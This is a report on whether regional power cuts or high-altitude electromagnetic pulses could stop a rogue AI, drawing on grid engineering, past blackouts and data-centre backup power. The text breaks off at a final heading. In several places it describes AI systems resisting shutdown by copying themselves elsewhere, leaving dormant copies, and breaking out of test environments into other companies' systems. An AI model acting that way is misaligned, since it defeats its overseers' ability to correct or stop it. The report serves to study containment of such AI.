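# The Feasibility and Collateral Cost of Disabling Electronics Across a Region

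## Two ways to disable electronics over a large area

Electronic equipment stops working when it loses electricity or when something damages its circuits. Either can happen to a whole region at once. Equipment failures have blacked out entire countries, and a nuclear explosion high above the Earth produces a burst of electromagnetic energy that can harm electronics over a wide area below. People who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) have asked whether a government could use these effects on purpose to stop harmful software running across a region, by disabling all the machines there at once.

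The question arises because advanced AI can run in many places at once. Vox reported in January 2026 that chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT already run across multiple data centres, and that a system that resisted shutdown could copy itself to any other servers it could reach. RAND, an American research organisation, ran an exercise four times in which participants played the president's senior security advisers during a global cyberattack by AI agents. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports that many of them thought an effective response might be nearly impossible because the agents had already spread so far. Drastic proposals tend to start from this problem. Michael Vermeer, a RAND scientist who worked on the exercise, told Vox that people "throw out these wild options as viable possibilities".

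Two ways to disable electronics across a region are to cut its power and to set off an electromagnetic pulse above it. A power cut leaves machines intact, so they work again when the electricity returns. A pulse may damage grid equipment, the machines plugged into the grid, or both.

### From power station to socket

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) lists transmission, substation and distribution as the three steps that bring electricity to a home. Near the power station, a transformer (a machine that changes voltage) raises the voltage before the electricity enters the transmission grid, the high-voltage network that carries it to local distribution lines. The high voltage reduces the power lost as heat. A line delivering power P at voltage V carries a current I = P/V, and a wire of resistance R turns I²R of that power into heat, so ten times the voltage gives a tenth of the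 current and a hundredth of the loss. At the far end of the grid, a substation lowers the voltage, distribution lines carry the electricity through the streets, and a last small transformer lowers the voltage again to the 120 or 230 volts of a wall socket.

The American grid has hundreds of thousands of miles of high-voltage line and millions of miles of low-voltage line, according to *Electricity in the U.S.*, by the Energy Information Administration (EIA). It connects thousands of power plants to hundreds of millions of customers. Most local grids connect to their neighbours so that each can draw on the others. As a result, a region's power can seldom be shut off from a single point, and a failure in one place can spread. Some parts are much harder to replace than others. A utility can replace a small transformer on a street pole in an afternoon, but a large power transformer on the transmission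 grid is custom-built and takes a long time to get.

Power lines store almost no electricity, so power stations and batteries must constantly supply as much as customers use, plus what the lines lose. Operators monitor this balance by measuring frequency, the number of cycles the alternating current completes each second. In a conventional power station, the frequency follows the speed of heavy spinning generators. When customers draw more than the stations supply, the generators make up the difference from their energy of motion, so they slow down and the frequency falls. When supply exceeds demand, the frequency rises. Britain's grid operator, the National Energy System Operator (NESO), must routinely keep the frequency within 0.5 hertz of 50 hertz and aims to stay within 0.2 hertz in normal conditions, according to NESO's *What is frequency?* Its control room asks generators to raise or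 lower their output to keep the frequency in range.

A large enough imbalance can make itself worse. Automatic equipment disconnects generators that are running too far from their proper speed to prevent damage, and each disconnection increases the shortage for the rest. Operators try to stop this with load shedding, the deliberate disconnection of some customers, but the grid collapses if that fails.

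A blackout is a complete loss of supply across an area, and the time to recover depends heavily on the condition of the grid. If an operator has disconnected customers from a grid that is still live, the operator can reconnect them by closing switches. If the grid itself has collapsed, engineers need a black start, in which they begin with the few power stations that can start without outside electricity and rebuild the network from those. Anyone who proposes to "turn off a region" therefore has to say which of these conditions they mean.

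Either kind of blackout affects electronic devices only by cutting off their power from the grid. A desktop computer stops at once. A phone or laptop runs until its battery is empty, and a building with on-site power (batteries, generators or its own power plant) may keep running for much longer.

### What a pulse adds

A 2019 presidential order, reproduced by The American Presidency Project, defines an electromagnetic pulse as "a burst of electromagnetic energy". The burst causes sudden voltages in wires and other conductors, and a circuit that receives more voltage than it can withstand will malfunction or fail.

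An electromagnetic pulse can come from a nuclear explosion at high altitude, specialised conventional munitions or non-nuclear devices that direct energy at a target. Its reach can be anywhere from highly local to continental, according to *Electromagnetic Pulse*, by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). CISA worries most about the high-altitude electromagnetic pulse (HEMP), which a nuclear explosion high above the Earth produces over a wide area. Specialists divide a HEMP into three successive parts, E1, E2 and E3. E1 is the fastest and matters most for small electronics, while E3 resembles a solar storm and matters most for the grid. CISA judges that an attacker with basic nuclear weapons and missiles might disrupt a region but would be unlikely to do catastrophic damage to the American grid on a continental scale.

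The effect of a pulse on any one machine is harder to predict than the effect of a power cut. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, distinguishes temporary disruption, which engineers call upset and a reset clears, from permanent damage to components. The difference matters to anyone hoping to stop software, because an upset machine works as before once it is restarted. A machine may also escape both and only lose power, possibly for a long time, in which case the pulse has the same effect on it as a power cut.

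| Event | Condition of the device | Files on the device | What must happen before it works again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power cut | Intact; stops once any battery or on-site power runs out | Intact | Electricity returns |
| Pulse damages the grid only | Intact; stops in the same way | Intact | Crews repair the grid |
| Pulse upsets the device | Frozen or malfunctioning | Usually intact | Someone restarts it, with electricity available |
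| Pulse damages the device | Broken | Depends on whether the storage failed too | Repair or replacement |

### Software that runs and software that waits

A computer stores its programs on a drive or memory chip that keeps its contents without electricity. To run a program, the computer copies it into working memory, which empties when the power goes out. A power cut therefore stops every running program but leaves the stored copies in place. This is why a computer still has its web browser after a storm cuts the power. Many ordinary programs also restart automatically when the computer does.

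AI systems follow the same rule, though their files are unusual. The core of a trained AI model is its weights, a file of numbers adjusted during training until the model performs well. Anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run the model, but storing the file takes much less hardware than running the model. A model with 8 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 16 gigabytes and fits on a good phone. One with a trillion weights takes up two terabytes and fits on a pocket-sized drive, but running it at a useful speed requires a rack of specialised processors with enough fast memory to hold it. So a consumer device (a phone, laptop, desktop computer, console or home appliance in private hands) could store a model that it cannot run.

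Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) point out in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* that running a finished AI model takes far less computing power than training it. The places that could run a dangerous system are therefore smaller, more numerous and less visible than the places that could have created it.

Some developers keep their models' weights secret, while others publish open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), in a November update, put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed models. Once a developer has released such a model, copies sit on drives in many countries, and nothing a government does to one region's electricity affects the copies elsewhere.

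Stopping a program is thus different from removing it. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, bases a response plan on this distinction. Containment comes first and takes away the system's capacity to operate, though the system may survive. Threat neutralisation must follow before anyone lifts the containment, or the original situation will return. Gruetzemacher writes that neutralisation may be straightforward when the incident was accidental, but may be far more challenging when a system works against the people trying to remove it, since it may leave dormant copies on devices across the network. Switching off a region's electricity can only contain the system. Colgan and colleagues add that even this may fail, because some agents seem able to move quickly to almost any device. If an agent can set itself up elsewhere faster than people can detect it and order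 a shutdown, cutting the power is unlikely to work.

### Loss of control and rogue AI

Loss of control, the situation that would prompt disabling electronics across a region, has several competing definitions. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, found no common, clear definition in either the AI literature or other safety-critical industries. The most convenient definition here comes from *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025): "situations where human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI", with unintended and potentially catastrophic results. Colgan and colleagues adopt this definition and distinguish loss of control from misuse by a human operator and from ordinary system failure, because in both of those cases the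 authorities can order an owner to act. Vermeer uses "rogue AI" to mean a system responsible for a loss of control.

The other definitions differ mainly in how severe the loss of control must be. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI* (2025), refers to people losing the ability "to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". A failure to control one model could meet that description. The definition in *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is stricter, requiring that the system be outside anyone's control and that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) requires "no clear path to regaining control", and also counts cases in which people hand over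 control passively, with no resistance from the machine. Neither of these stricter definitions covers a misbehaving system that a technician can stop by unplugging one server, and the regional measures make sense only for cases that meet one of them.

There is disagreement about how close such a case might be. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues wrote that current systems posed no immediate risk of loss of control, and that the likelihood and timing of the risk were uncertain. That summer AI models from two leading developers broke into other organisations' computers during security tests. OpenAI's models used a previously unknown flaw to reach the internet and then entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models; Anthropic's first review of its own tests found intrusions into three outside companies, according to *AI models are escaping their cages*, from the office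 of US Representative Ted Lieu. The Singapore document, from August, still treats the evidence as relevant to particular capabilities, not as showing that today's systems could cause a full loss of control. The incidents set off a public debate about emergency shutdown. In *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Vermeer told Hall that local cutoffs could be enough for the incidents so far but that a global one would be "almost impossible".

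### How to judge the two measures

An assessment of a regional shutdown has to cover how much it switches off, how long the outage lasts, how much it harms people, and what happens to the software.

Measuring the extent of the disruption requires counting the machines that stop, after allowing for batteries, generators and shielding, and whatever else stops with them. CISA expects the harm from a severe pulse to cascade from one kind of infrastructure to the next, and lists communications, water and wastewater systems, and transport alongside the grid. The harm to people includes illness, lost income and excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected for the same place and season. Assessing the effect on the software requires knowing whether running copies have stopped, whether stored copies survive and can start again, and whether other copies were already outside the region.

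A power outage can endanger people long before it erases stored software. A file on a drive lasts for years without electricity, while a patient who depends on dialysis or a home oxygen machine may be in danger within days, or much sooner. A government that tried to outlast stored software by leaving the power off would need its own population to survive for years without it.

The evidence is also stronger for blackouts than for high-altitude pulses. Large blackouts happen often enough for engineers and doctors to have studied many of them. Nobody has observed a high-altitude pulse over a society full of modern electronics, and Vermeer thinks its effects are probably unknowable unless someone sets one off. Estimates therefore rely on laboratory tests and models, which deserve less confidence than the record of actual outages. The discussion below draws only on published effects and assessments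 of both measures, and leaves out how anyone would carry them out.

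## Deliberate grid shutdowns and what they achieved

Utilities have often cut power on purpose to protect a grid that is short of electricity or to stop their lines from starting fires. Armies have often done it to weaken an enemy. None of the shutdowns described here was meant to stop computers, so they are evidence of how much of a region loses power and for how long, but not of what happens to software.

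### Why a regional grid has no single switch

The organisation that balances a grid often owns few of the lines that reach customers. Generating companies run the power stations, one or more companies own the transmission grid, and local distribution companies own the wires in the streets. The United States has roughly 3,000 electric utilities. To reduce demand, the grid operator usually has to instruct other companies to disconnect their customers.

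During a blackout in the Ukrainian city of Dnipro on 4 December 2026, the state transmission grid operator, Ukrenergo, ordered emergency cuts and the private energy company DTEK carried them out locally. DTEK told customers that it could reconnect them only after Ukrenergo lifted its restrictions, according to UNN's *Блэкаут в Днепре и области 4 декабря*. In California, neighbouring companies decide separately whether to shut off power. In October 2019, while Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) was cutting off customers in the north of the state, SDG&E, which serves San Diego, was considering a shutoff based on its own evidence.

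Because the network divides into many small parts, operators can disconnect one district and leave the next one running. This lets them spare hospitals, water works and other essential sites, or reconnect them first. In Dnipro, most critical infrastructure had electricity again while some homes were still without it. Under Britain's plan for severe shortages, sites such as major hospitals can apply for protection from rotating power cuts. Homes and offices on the same line as a protected site often keep their power too.

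A government that wanted to black out a whole region would therefore need many control rooms to act together, even where the law allowed it to give the order. It would also have to tell them to drop the exemptions, or accept that many computers would stay on.

### How operators decide, announce and end a shutdown

Before shedding load in a shortage, operators generally try milder steps, such as importing electricity, asking the public to use less, and calling on factories that have agreed to cut their demand. If these are not enough, the operator calculates how much demand to cut and divides the cut among the distribution companies, which disconnect groups of customers in turn for a few hours at a time. Ukraine has used such managed outages to keep its whole system from collapsing at moments of peak stress, according to bne IntelliNews' *Ukraine's wartime grid offers ten lessons in energy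 resilience, IEA says*.

The public usually learns of scheduled cuts from a timetable. On 5 December 2026 Ukraine announced round-the-clock scheduled outages in most regions for the next day. h.ua's *6 грудня в більшості областей запровадять цілодобові відключення електроенергії* (2026) reported that between one and three groups of customers would be off at a time, that industry would face separate consumption limits, and that local distribution companies would publish the hours. "Round-the-clock" means that the timetable covers the whole day, not that anyone would lose power for all of it. The operator orders emergency cuts at short notice when the grid is in immediate danger, and customers may get no warning.

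Power lines can start fires when strong winds blow branches into them or knock them down, so some companies switch off lines in dry, windy weather even when there is no shortage of electricity. The company decides on these wildfire shutoffs itself. SDG&E listed what it considered in October 2019, including almost ten years of local wind measurements, reports from observers beside the lines, fires already burning elsewhere in the state, and the chance that firefighting aircraft would be unavailable.

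The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) sets the rules on warning and reporting. After destructive fires in 2017, it extended rules from 2012 to all the state's investor-owned electric companies and strengthened the requirements for notifying the public. It added more notification guidelines in 2019, according to a CPUC presentation. Companies restore power once the weather is safe and crews have checked the lines.

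Both practices end on a measurable condition, either when supply catches up with demand or when the wind drops. A shutdown meant to stop an AI system would have no such end point, because nobody could measure whether any copies remained.

### California's wildfire shutoffs of October 2019

The best-documented planned shutoff of recent years began on 9 October 2019, when PG&E cut power across much of northern California. Los Angeles Times' *PG&E failed to notify 23,000 of blackouts* (2019) reports the company's count of 729,000 customers affected between 9 and 12 October. A customer is an account, usually a household or a business, so the number of people was higher. CPUC (2019) estimated it at 2 million, or about one Californian in twenty, and called the event the largest of its kind in the state's history. A larger PG&E shutoff began on 26 October and reached more than 900,000 customers.

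These outages were long for planned ones, but they still lasted only days. PG&E's earlier wildfire shutoffs, up to the end of 2018, had lasted about 27 hours on average, according to figures in the CPUC presentation. PG&E also carried out a smaller shutoff between the two largest events, from 23 to 25 October, cutting off about 177,000 customers in four phases across four areas as the wind moved.

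PG&E had days to prepare for the first event but failed to notify about 23,000 customers, or about 3 percent of those it should have warned. They included 500 people with medical conditions, for whom a warning mattered most. Some customers had no contact details on file. PG&E missed others because it was rearranging its network during the shutoff, which changed who would lose power.

Marybel Batjer, the CPUC's president, said "failures in execution" and the size of the event had created a situation that "should never be repeated". Her order of 14 October cited significant problems with communication, coordination and management. PG&E's website had also failed while customers were trying to find out whether they would lose power. PG&E's chief executive, Bill Johnson, acknowledged the hardship but told reporters that the shutoff "was the right decision", Utility Dive reported. Both could be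 right, since Batjer objected mainly to how PG&E had carried out the shutoff.

The CPUC opened a formal investigation on 13 November. The same day, according to CPUC's *October 2019 PSPS Events*, it announced measures to hold communications companies accountable, and its president wrote to the mobile phone carriers. In 2021 it penalised PG&E $106 million for its handling of the autumn 2019 shutoffs.

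California is close to the best case for an orderly shutdown. The company controlled its own lines, nobody resisted, it had notice from weather forecasts, and a regulator had written rules in advance. Even so, when it cut power to a twentieth of the state's population for a few days, it made mistakes that took two years to settle. An emergency order against software would allow far less preparation, and any public warning might also reach the system the order was meant to stop.

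### Serbia in 1999

NATO, the Western military alliance, bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days in 1999 during the war over Kosovo. Its early attacks on the electricity supply caused temporary outages. *NATO Warplanes Jolt Yugoslav Power Grid* (Bennett and Coll, 1999) reported that after three consecutive nights of heavier attacks in late May, there were extensive blackouts in Belgrade, Novi Sad and Nis, Serbia's three largest cities, and millions of people had no electricity or water.

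Estimates of the largest blackout are close. The U.S. Air Force's official history, *1999*, puts one outage at 70 percent of Serbia, while Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Echoes From Allied Force* gives "as much as 80 percent" at a time. Both figures come from the attacking side, which had some interest in a high number, and neither source describes a complete blackout. The magazine also reports that the campaign destroyed 35 percent of Serbia's electric power capacity. That figure is far lower because it counts only lasting damage, and much of the equipment that stopped working had not been destroyed.

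After one night of attacks in May, the Serbian power company restored supply by noon to priority customers in the capital, such as hospitals and bakeries, according to a state news agency report relayed by Democracy Now!. The attacks then resumed, and for several weeks Serbia repeatedly lost power and partly restored it. The blackouts lasted only as long as the bombing outpaced the repair crews.

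A permanent blackout may never have been the aim. RAND's *The Conflict over Kosovo* treats the bombing as an instrument of coercion and studies its effects on Serbia's people and leaders. The Yugoslav president, Slobodan Milosevic, agreed in early June to end the conflict. The Serbian case therefore shows fairly well what a large air force achieved against a small country's grid, but not what a longer campaign would have done.

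### Ukraine since 2022

Russia's campaign against Ukraine's electricity supply has lasted far longer and is a closer test of whether sustained attack can shut down a large modern grid. Ukraine's energy ministry has counted nearly 6,000 attacks on the energy system since the full-scale invasion of February 2022, according to *Racing against the next winter* (2026), an assessment by the Polish research institute OSW.

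Before 2022, Ukraine had about 38 gigawatts of generating capacity that it could turn up or down on demand. It lost 19 gigawatts of this to occupation, destruction and damage in the first year of the war, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body. By September 2024, more than two-thirds of pre-war capacity was unavailable, according to the IEA's *10 key energy actions that can help safeguard Ukraine's fragile energy security* (2024). Repairs then restored some of it, and the energy ministry expected to have 17.6 gigawatts for the winter of 2025–26. OSW estimates that attacks that winter damaged or destroyed about 9 more gigawatts, over half of what had been available.

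Customers did not lose electricity in the same proportion. Ukraine probably came closest to a total shutdown on 23 November 2022, when the energy ministry reported that the vast majority of consumers had lost power. All the country's nuclear power stations disconnected from the grid, but they reconnected within about two days. Since then, attacks have usually caused large but partial outages, followed by a long period of rationing.

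The winter of 2025–26 was the hardest so far. Emergency outages often hit millions of people, and the authorities imposed rolling cuts nationwide. The United Nations' *Attacks against Ukraine's energy infrastructure and update on the human rights situation* reports that people at times had electricity for only a couple of hours a day. OSW records some outages of more than 24 hours and says conditions were worst in Kyiv, Odesa and the cities east of the Dnieper, and milder in the centre and west. On 31 January outages spread through seven regions and into neighbouring Moldova.

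Imports from neighbouring countries covered about a fifth of Ukraine's electricity consumption during the winter months. From mid-March, households faced no restrictions on some days, and outages after new attacks lasted only a few hours and did not reach the whole country. OSW concludes that Russia "failed to paralyse" the system but left it much weaker.

The attacks intensified again in the autumn of 2026. In mid-November almost 700,000 families were without power across the country, more than 203,000 of them around Kyiv, where repairs were taking four days. Mukhina (2026), in *Russia cuts power to more than 203,000 families around Kyiv*, attributes the national figure to President Volodymyr Zelenskyy. A shorter blackout hit Dnipro and two surrounding districts on the morning of 4 December. Power was returning to parts of the city by nine that evening, and by the next morning the region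 was going back to its usual schedule of power cuts, according to Ukrinform's *На Дніпропетровщині після масштабного знеструмлення повертають графіки відключень світла* (2026).

Forecasts for the rest of the winter point to a power shortage rather than a shutdown. DiXi Group, a Ukrainian energy think tank, expects supply to fall short of demand until the end of March 2027 even if Russia causes no further serious damage. Izvestia Ukraine's *Погодинні відключення світла в Україні триватимуть до кінця березня 2027 року* (2026) reports the group's estimate that 11 to 12 percent of electricity demand over the winter could go unmet, with the gap reaching as much as 6.7 gigawatts at peak hours. The IEA puts peak demand in the winter of 2023–24 at 18 gigawatts, so if demand is still close to that, well over half of it would be met even in the worst hours.

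After more than four years of attacks by a major military power, Ukraine's grid is still expected to meet nearly nine-tenths of demand this winter. The shortfall causes severe suffering, and some districts fare much worse than the average, going without power for days. But a couple of hours of electricity a day is enough to charge a phone or a laptop, and rotating cuts never turn off every machine in a region at once.

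Ukraine has also attacked Russia's grid. The UN report mentions reported electricity and heating outages in the Belgorod region, but its summary gives no durations.

### Caracas and Gaza

Parts of Caracas lost power on 3 January 2026 during the American operation that captured the Venezuelan leader, Nicolás Maduro. President Donald Trump said that the lights of the city "were largely turned off", but the evidence collected in CyberScoop's *The Caracas operation suggests cyber was part of the plan* (2026) points to something much smaller. Valentina Aguana, a Venezuelan systems engineer whose team was working in the country, said that the outages affected very few areas and lasted from a few minutes to a couple of hours. Patrick Miller, who runs a security company for the electricity sector, had seen no real proof of a widespread outage. Whatever the cause, which is still in dispute, the outages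 are poor evidence that anyone can switch off a capital city at will.

Gaza is the strongest counterexample to the pattern of short or partial outages. Israel stopped supplying electricity to the territory after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, and Gaza's only power station ran out of fuel on 11 October. The UN's humanitarian office dates the territory's electricity blackout from that day, and it lasted well over a year. Tigray, a region of several million people in northern Ethiopia, also went without grid electricity for long periods during the war of 2020–22. UN investigators reported that the federal government had suspended electricity and other basic services there for months.

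A grid can therefore be shut down almost completely and for a long time. But Gaza is small and depended on outsiders for electricity and fuel, and the blackout was part of a war and siege that devastated the population. Even there, people with solar panels or generators kept some equipment running.

### Size, completeness and duration

| Shutdown | Greatest extent | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| California, 9–12 October 2019 | About 2 million people, a twentieth of the state | Up to a few days |
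| Serbia, May 1999 | 70 to 80 percent of the country at a time | Repeated outages over several weeks, with some supply back within hours |
| Ukraine, since 2022 | Most consumers, briefly, in November 2022; rotating cuts in most regions since | Usually hours, sometimes days; the shortage itself has lasted years |
| Caracas, January 2026 | A few areas of the city | Minutes to a couple of hours |
| Gaza, from October 2023 | The whole territory's grid | More than a year |

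Outside besieged territories such as Gaza and Tigray, deliberate shutdowns have been widespread or long, but not both. In the most widespread ones, in Serbia and in Ukraine in 2022, power began to return within hours or days. Most of the long ones have been rotating outages that operators used to spread a shortage among customers. Two other cases fit this pattern less well. In February 2021, Texas operators cut off power to millions of people during a winter storm, some of them for days, and the bombing of Iraq in 1991 crippled the national grid for months.

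The wartime cases may understate what a government could do to its own grid. In Serbia and Ukraine, engineers were working to restore power, whereas a government could order its own engineers to leave it off. It would not need to damage anything, and it could drop the exemptions for essential sites. The nearest example is Tigray, where the federal government withheld power for months, but from a region largely held by its opponents in a civil war. Such a shutdown is probably limited less by technical constraints than by how much harm a government is willing to do to its own people.

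## What keeps running when the grid is off

Even if a government managed to cut grid power to every customer in a region, many computers there would keep working. Phones and laptops have batteries, and hospitals, telephone companies and most data centres have backup power equipment for occasional grid failures. How long each device or site keeps running depends mainly on how much energy it has stored and whether anyone can bring more.

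The closest thing to a test came on 28 April 2025, when the grid of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed shortly after 12:30 p.m. Spanish time. *Blackout and System Restoration on the Iberian Peninsula* (Linnert, Burlakin et al., 2025) reports that about 60 million people lost power. Engineers were again meeting about half of Spain's demand by 11 p.m. and almost all of it by 7 a.m. the next day. The blackout is therefore good evidence about the first several hours without a grid, but it was too short to show what happens on the second day.

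| Equipment | Power source without the grid | Rough endurance |
|---|---|---|
| Desktop computer or home router | None, unless the owner has a backup battery | Stops at once |
| Phone | Its own battery | A few hours of heavy use, a day or two of light use |
| Laptop | Its own battery | An hour or two of heavy use, five to ten hours of light use |
| Mobile mast | Batteries, sometimes a generator | A few hours; three days where regulators require it |
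| Home with solar panels and a battery | The battery, which the panels recharge | About half a day of normal use; no fixed limit at low use |
| Hospital | Generators | Up to about four days, longer with fuel deliveries |
| Data centre | Batteries for minutes, then generators | Half a day to three days, longer with fuel deliveries |

### Homes, phones and hospitals

Like a desktop computer, a home router shuts off as soon as the power fails, so home broadband goes down even when the provider's equipment still works. Some people plug their computer into a small backup battery, which usually gives them several minutes to save their work. The same battery could run a router for several hours, because a router draws only about 10 watts.

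A modern phone battery stores 15 to 20 watt-hours. That may last two days for someone who only checks messages, but a phone working hard uses about 5 watts and would run out in three or four hours. Most laptops store 50 to 100 watt-hours, enough for five to ten hours at 10 watts or one to two hours at 50. Running an AI model uses a lot of power on either device, so a battery that lasts all day for reading would run a model for a small part of the day. Power banks and car sockets can recharge both.

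Phones also need a working mast to reach the internet. Masts generally have batteries, and some have generators. When the power failed in Portugal in April 2025, traffic on one of the operator MEO's mobile networks more than doubled as people turned to their phones for news. It then fell over several hours to about half the level of the week before, according to *How the April 28, 2025, power outage in Portugal and Spain impacted* (2025) by Cloudflare, a company that delivers traffic for many websites. In a first-hand account from Lisbon in Cloudflare's *Internet disruptions*, the mobile networks were also still up for the first couple of hours. The later decline could have come from dead masts, dead phones or congestion, and it is impossible to tell which from the measurements.

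Mobile phone masts keep working longer in a power cut where regulators require it. After the 2019 power shutoffs to prevent wildfires, California ordered mobile companies to keep basic service running for 72 hours in areas with a high fire risk.

Most rooftop solar systems switch off when the grid fails, so that they do not send electricity into wires that repair crews believe are dead. A home that also has a battery, and a switch that separates it from the grid, can keep running. One popular home battery stores 13.5 kilowatt-hours, enough to run an average American household, which uses nearly 30 a day, for about 11 hours. If the household ran only a router and a laptop, which together draw 30 watts, the battery would in theory last more than two weeks, and the panels would recharge it on any sunny day. Such homes are a minority, but Germany alone has well over a million home batteries.

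Hospitals rely mostly on diesel generators, which start within seconds and power operating theatres, intensive care and other essential services. Power Technology reported that during the Iberian blackout, hospitals in Madrid and Catalonia kept critical patients on backup power and postponed all routine work. Under American accreditation rules, hospitals have long had to plan for 96 hours without outside supplies, but they don't have to store enough fuel to last that long. Some generators fail much sooner. When Hurricane Sandy flooded part of New York in 2012, one large hospital lost its backup power on the first night and had to evacuate about 300 patients.

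### How a data centre moves to its own power

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the continent's grids, describes in its *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* how data centres switch to backup power. An uninterruptible power supply (UPS) sits between the grid and the servers, and its batteries and electronics take over instantly when the grid voltage is abnormal. Some data centres have a few large units of 2 to 5 megawatts, and others have thousands of small ones in the server racks. After a brief disturbance, the UPS returns the servers to grid power almost immediately. In an outage, the batteries power the servers until a generator starts and supplies the UPS. Another design replaces the batteries with a heavy spinning wheel, whose momentum supplies electricity while a diesel engine starts.

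Cooling equipment also needs backup power, because tightly packed servers soon overheat without cooling. When everything works, users don't notice the outage. Shalin Savalia, who designs data-centre power systems at Amazon Web Services, writes in Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* that the "facility keeps computing without dropping a transaction".

How long a data centre can run without the grid depends mostly on its fuel. The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres, requires at least 12 hours of fuel on site, and many operators store enough for one to three days and have contracts for more. Suppliers could struggle to honour those contracts in a regional blackout, when hospitals and waterworks need diesel too. A generator burns roughly a quarter of a litre per kilowatt-hour, so a 100-megawatt data centre would need about 600,000 litres a day, or 20 large tanker loads.

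Backup generators can fail for reasons other than a lack of fuel. *When the Lights Went Out*, Hohlfeld's summary of a peer-reviewed study, reports that diesel generators at one major data centre began to fail hours into the Iberian blackout, and parts of the building lost power. The failure there disrupted global internet routing more than the national blackout had. But generators can power a network for years if fuel keeps arriving. The Internet Society reports that most internet infrastructure in Lebanon, where the grid fails constantly, runs mainly on generators.

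Some large computing sites have no backup power. Cryptocurrency miners usually run without a UPS or generators, according to slides from the Texas grid operator published by the CIGRE US National Committee (2025). *An Atlanta computing hall built for an estimated 304,279 chips skipped backup* (Rojas, 2026) describes a huge AI data centre that also does without them. Its engineers rely on the local grid being available 99.99 percent of the time, or all but about 53 minutes a year. Other AI developers may make the same choice, because backup for so many chips is expensive and a company training a model can save its progress and resume later. A regional blackout could then stop some of the largest AI sites at once, while nearby laptops kept running on battery power.

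### Northern Virginia, 2024 to 2026

The best evidence that data centres can disconnect from the grid and keep working comes from unplanned events in Northern Virginia, which has more than 200 data centres in about 30 square miles.

On the evening of 10 July 2024, a device that protects a high-voltage line from lightning failed. Automatic equipment disconnected the line and tried several times to reconnect it, causing six very brief dips in voltage within 82 seconds. Demand on the grid fell by around 1,500 megawatts. NERC found that all of the lost demand came from data centres and that no utility had disconnected them. Their own controls had moved them to backup power. Some of those controls count disturbances and, after several in quick succession, keep the site on backup until staff reconnect it by hand, so about 1,260 megawatts stayed off the grid for hours.

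Reuters reported that 60 data centres had switched to on-site generators. *Data Center Event*, a NERC presentation (Bauer, 2025), instead counts about 60 "load points", so the number of separate buildings is a little uncertain. Each load point dropped between 2 and 85 megawatts.

A similar event followed on 17 February 2025. PJM, which operates the grid in Virginia and all or part of a dozen other states, also puts this one at about 1,500 megawatts. Utility Dive reports that NERC's figure for what appears to be the same event is 1,800 megawatts.

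The third was much larger. At 7:56 a.m. on 22 July 2026, part of a high-voltage line came loose from its fitting, and data centres using 2,970 megawatts disconnected from the grid. Losing so much demand at once pushed up the voltage, and a second group, using 1,099 megawatts, disconnected in response. PJM gives the overall loss as about 3,800 megawatts, slightly less than the two groups combined. That was nearly 4 percent of demand on its system and comparable to the output of three or four large nuclear reactors. *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) describes it as the largest such event PJM had experienced. According to the preliminary findings published with Wharton's slides, the data centres were back on the grid within 30 minutes.

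These events tested the changeover but not the fuel supply, because the wider grid stayed live and the generators never had to run for days. By the same rough arithmetic as before, supplying 3,800 megawatts from diesel would take about 23 million litres a day, or more than 700 tanker loads. Deliveries on that scale probably couldn't continue for long in a region without power. A cluster this size would probably shrink over the first few days to the sites with the most fuel or the highest priority.

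Grid operators dislike these sudden disconnections because the surplus electricity can damage equipment or set off further failures. Federal regulators have ordered NERC to submit the first mandatory standards for large computing sites by the end of 2026, and PJM expects rules in 2027 on staying connected through brief voltage dips. The rules should make unplanned disconnections rarer, but data centres will still have their generators, which PJM counts on in emergencies. During a heatwave in July 2026, PJM warned large customers that they might have to be ready to switch to backup power within 15 minutes, though it did not need the measure, according to ReliabilityFirst.

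### Data centres with their own power plants

A growing number of data centre developers want to avoid the grid altogether, mainly because a connection can take years. In July 2026, Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* cited a count by the research firm Cleanview of 59 data centres that plan to generate electricity on site with gas turbines, generators or fuel cells. Together they would have a capacity of about 90 gigawatts, though many would also use the grid. Occam Edge, a firm that analyses infrastructure risk, tracks a smaller group of 12 projects that would use on-site power as their main supply. Their announced capacity is about 10.6 gigawatts, nearly three times what left the grid in Virginia in July 2026.

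Several announced off-grid projects have run into trouble. That month New Mexico's top land official rejected a gas pipeline for the fuel cells of Project Jupiter, a 2.5-gigawatt campus for Oracle, a decision that could delay the campus by years. A week later the gas turbines at a smaller off-grid site in Virginia failed for 24 hours. The site switched to diesel generators, and neighbours complained of noise and burning lungs. A project in Abilene, Texas, part of OpenAI's Stargate programme, reportedly went offline for days at a time because of problems with power and cooling. Colossus 1, which Elon Musk's company xAI built quickly with mobile gas turbines, has since connected to the grid. The energy investor Jigar Shah told Axios that off-grid power was "a flimsy way to deploy AI" and predicted that much of the planned capacity would never be built.

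Shah may well be right about the total, but even a few such sites matter for a regional shutdown. Cutting the grid would not stop them, and their turbines run on piped gas, so they would not depend on tankers either. The gas might stop flowing in a long blackout, because some pipelines use electric pumps. To stop the sites sooner, a government would have to deal with their owners directly.

### How much of the internet stopped in Spain and Portugal

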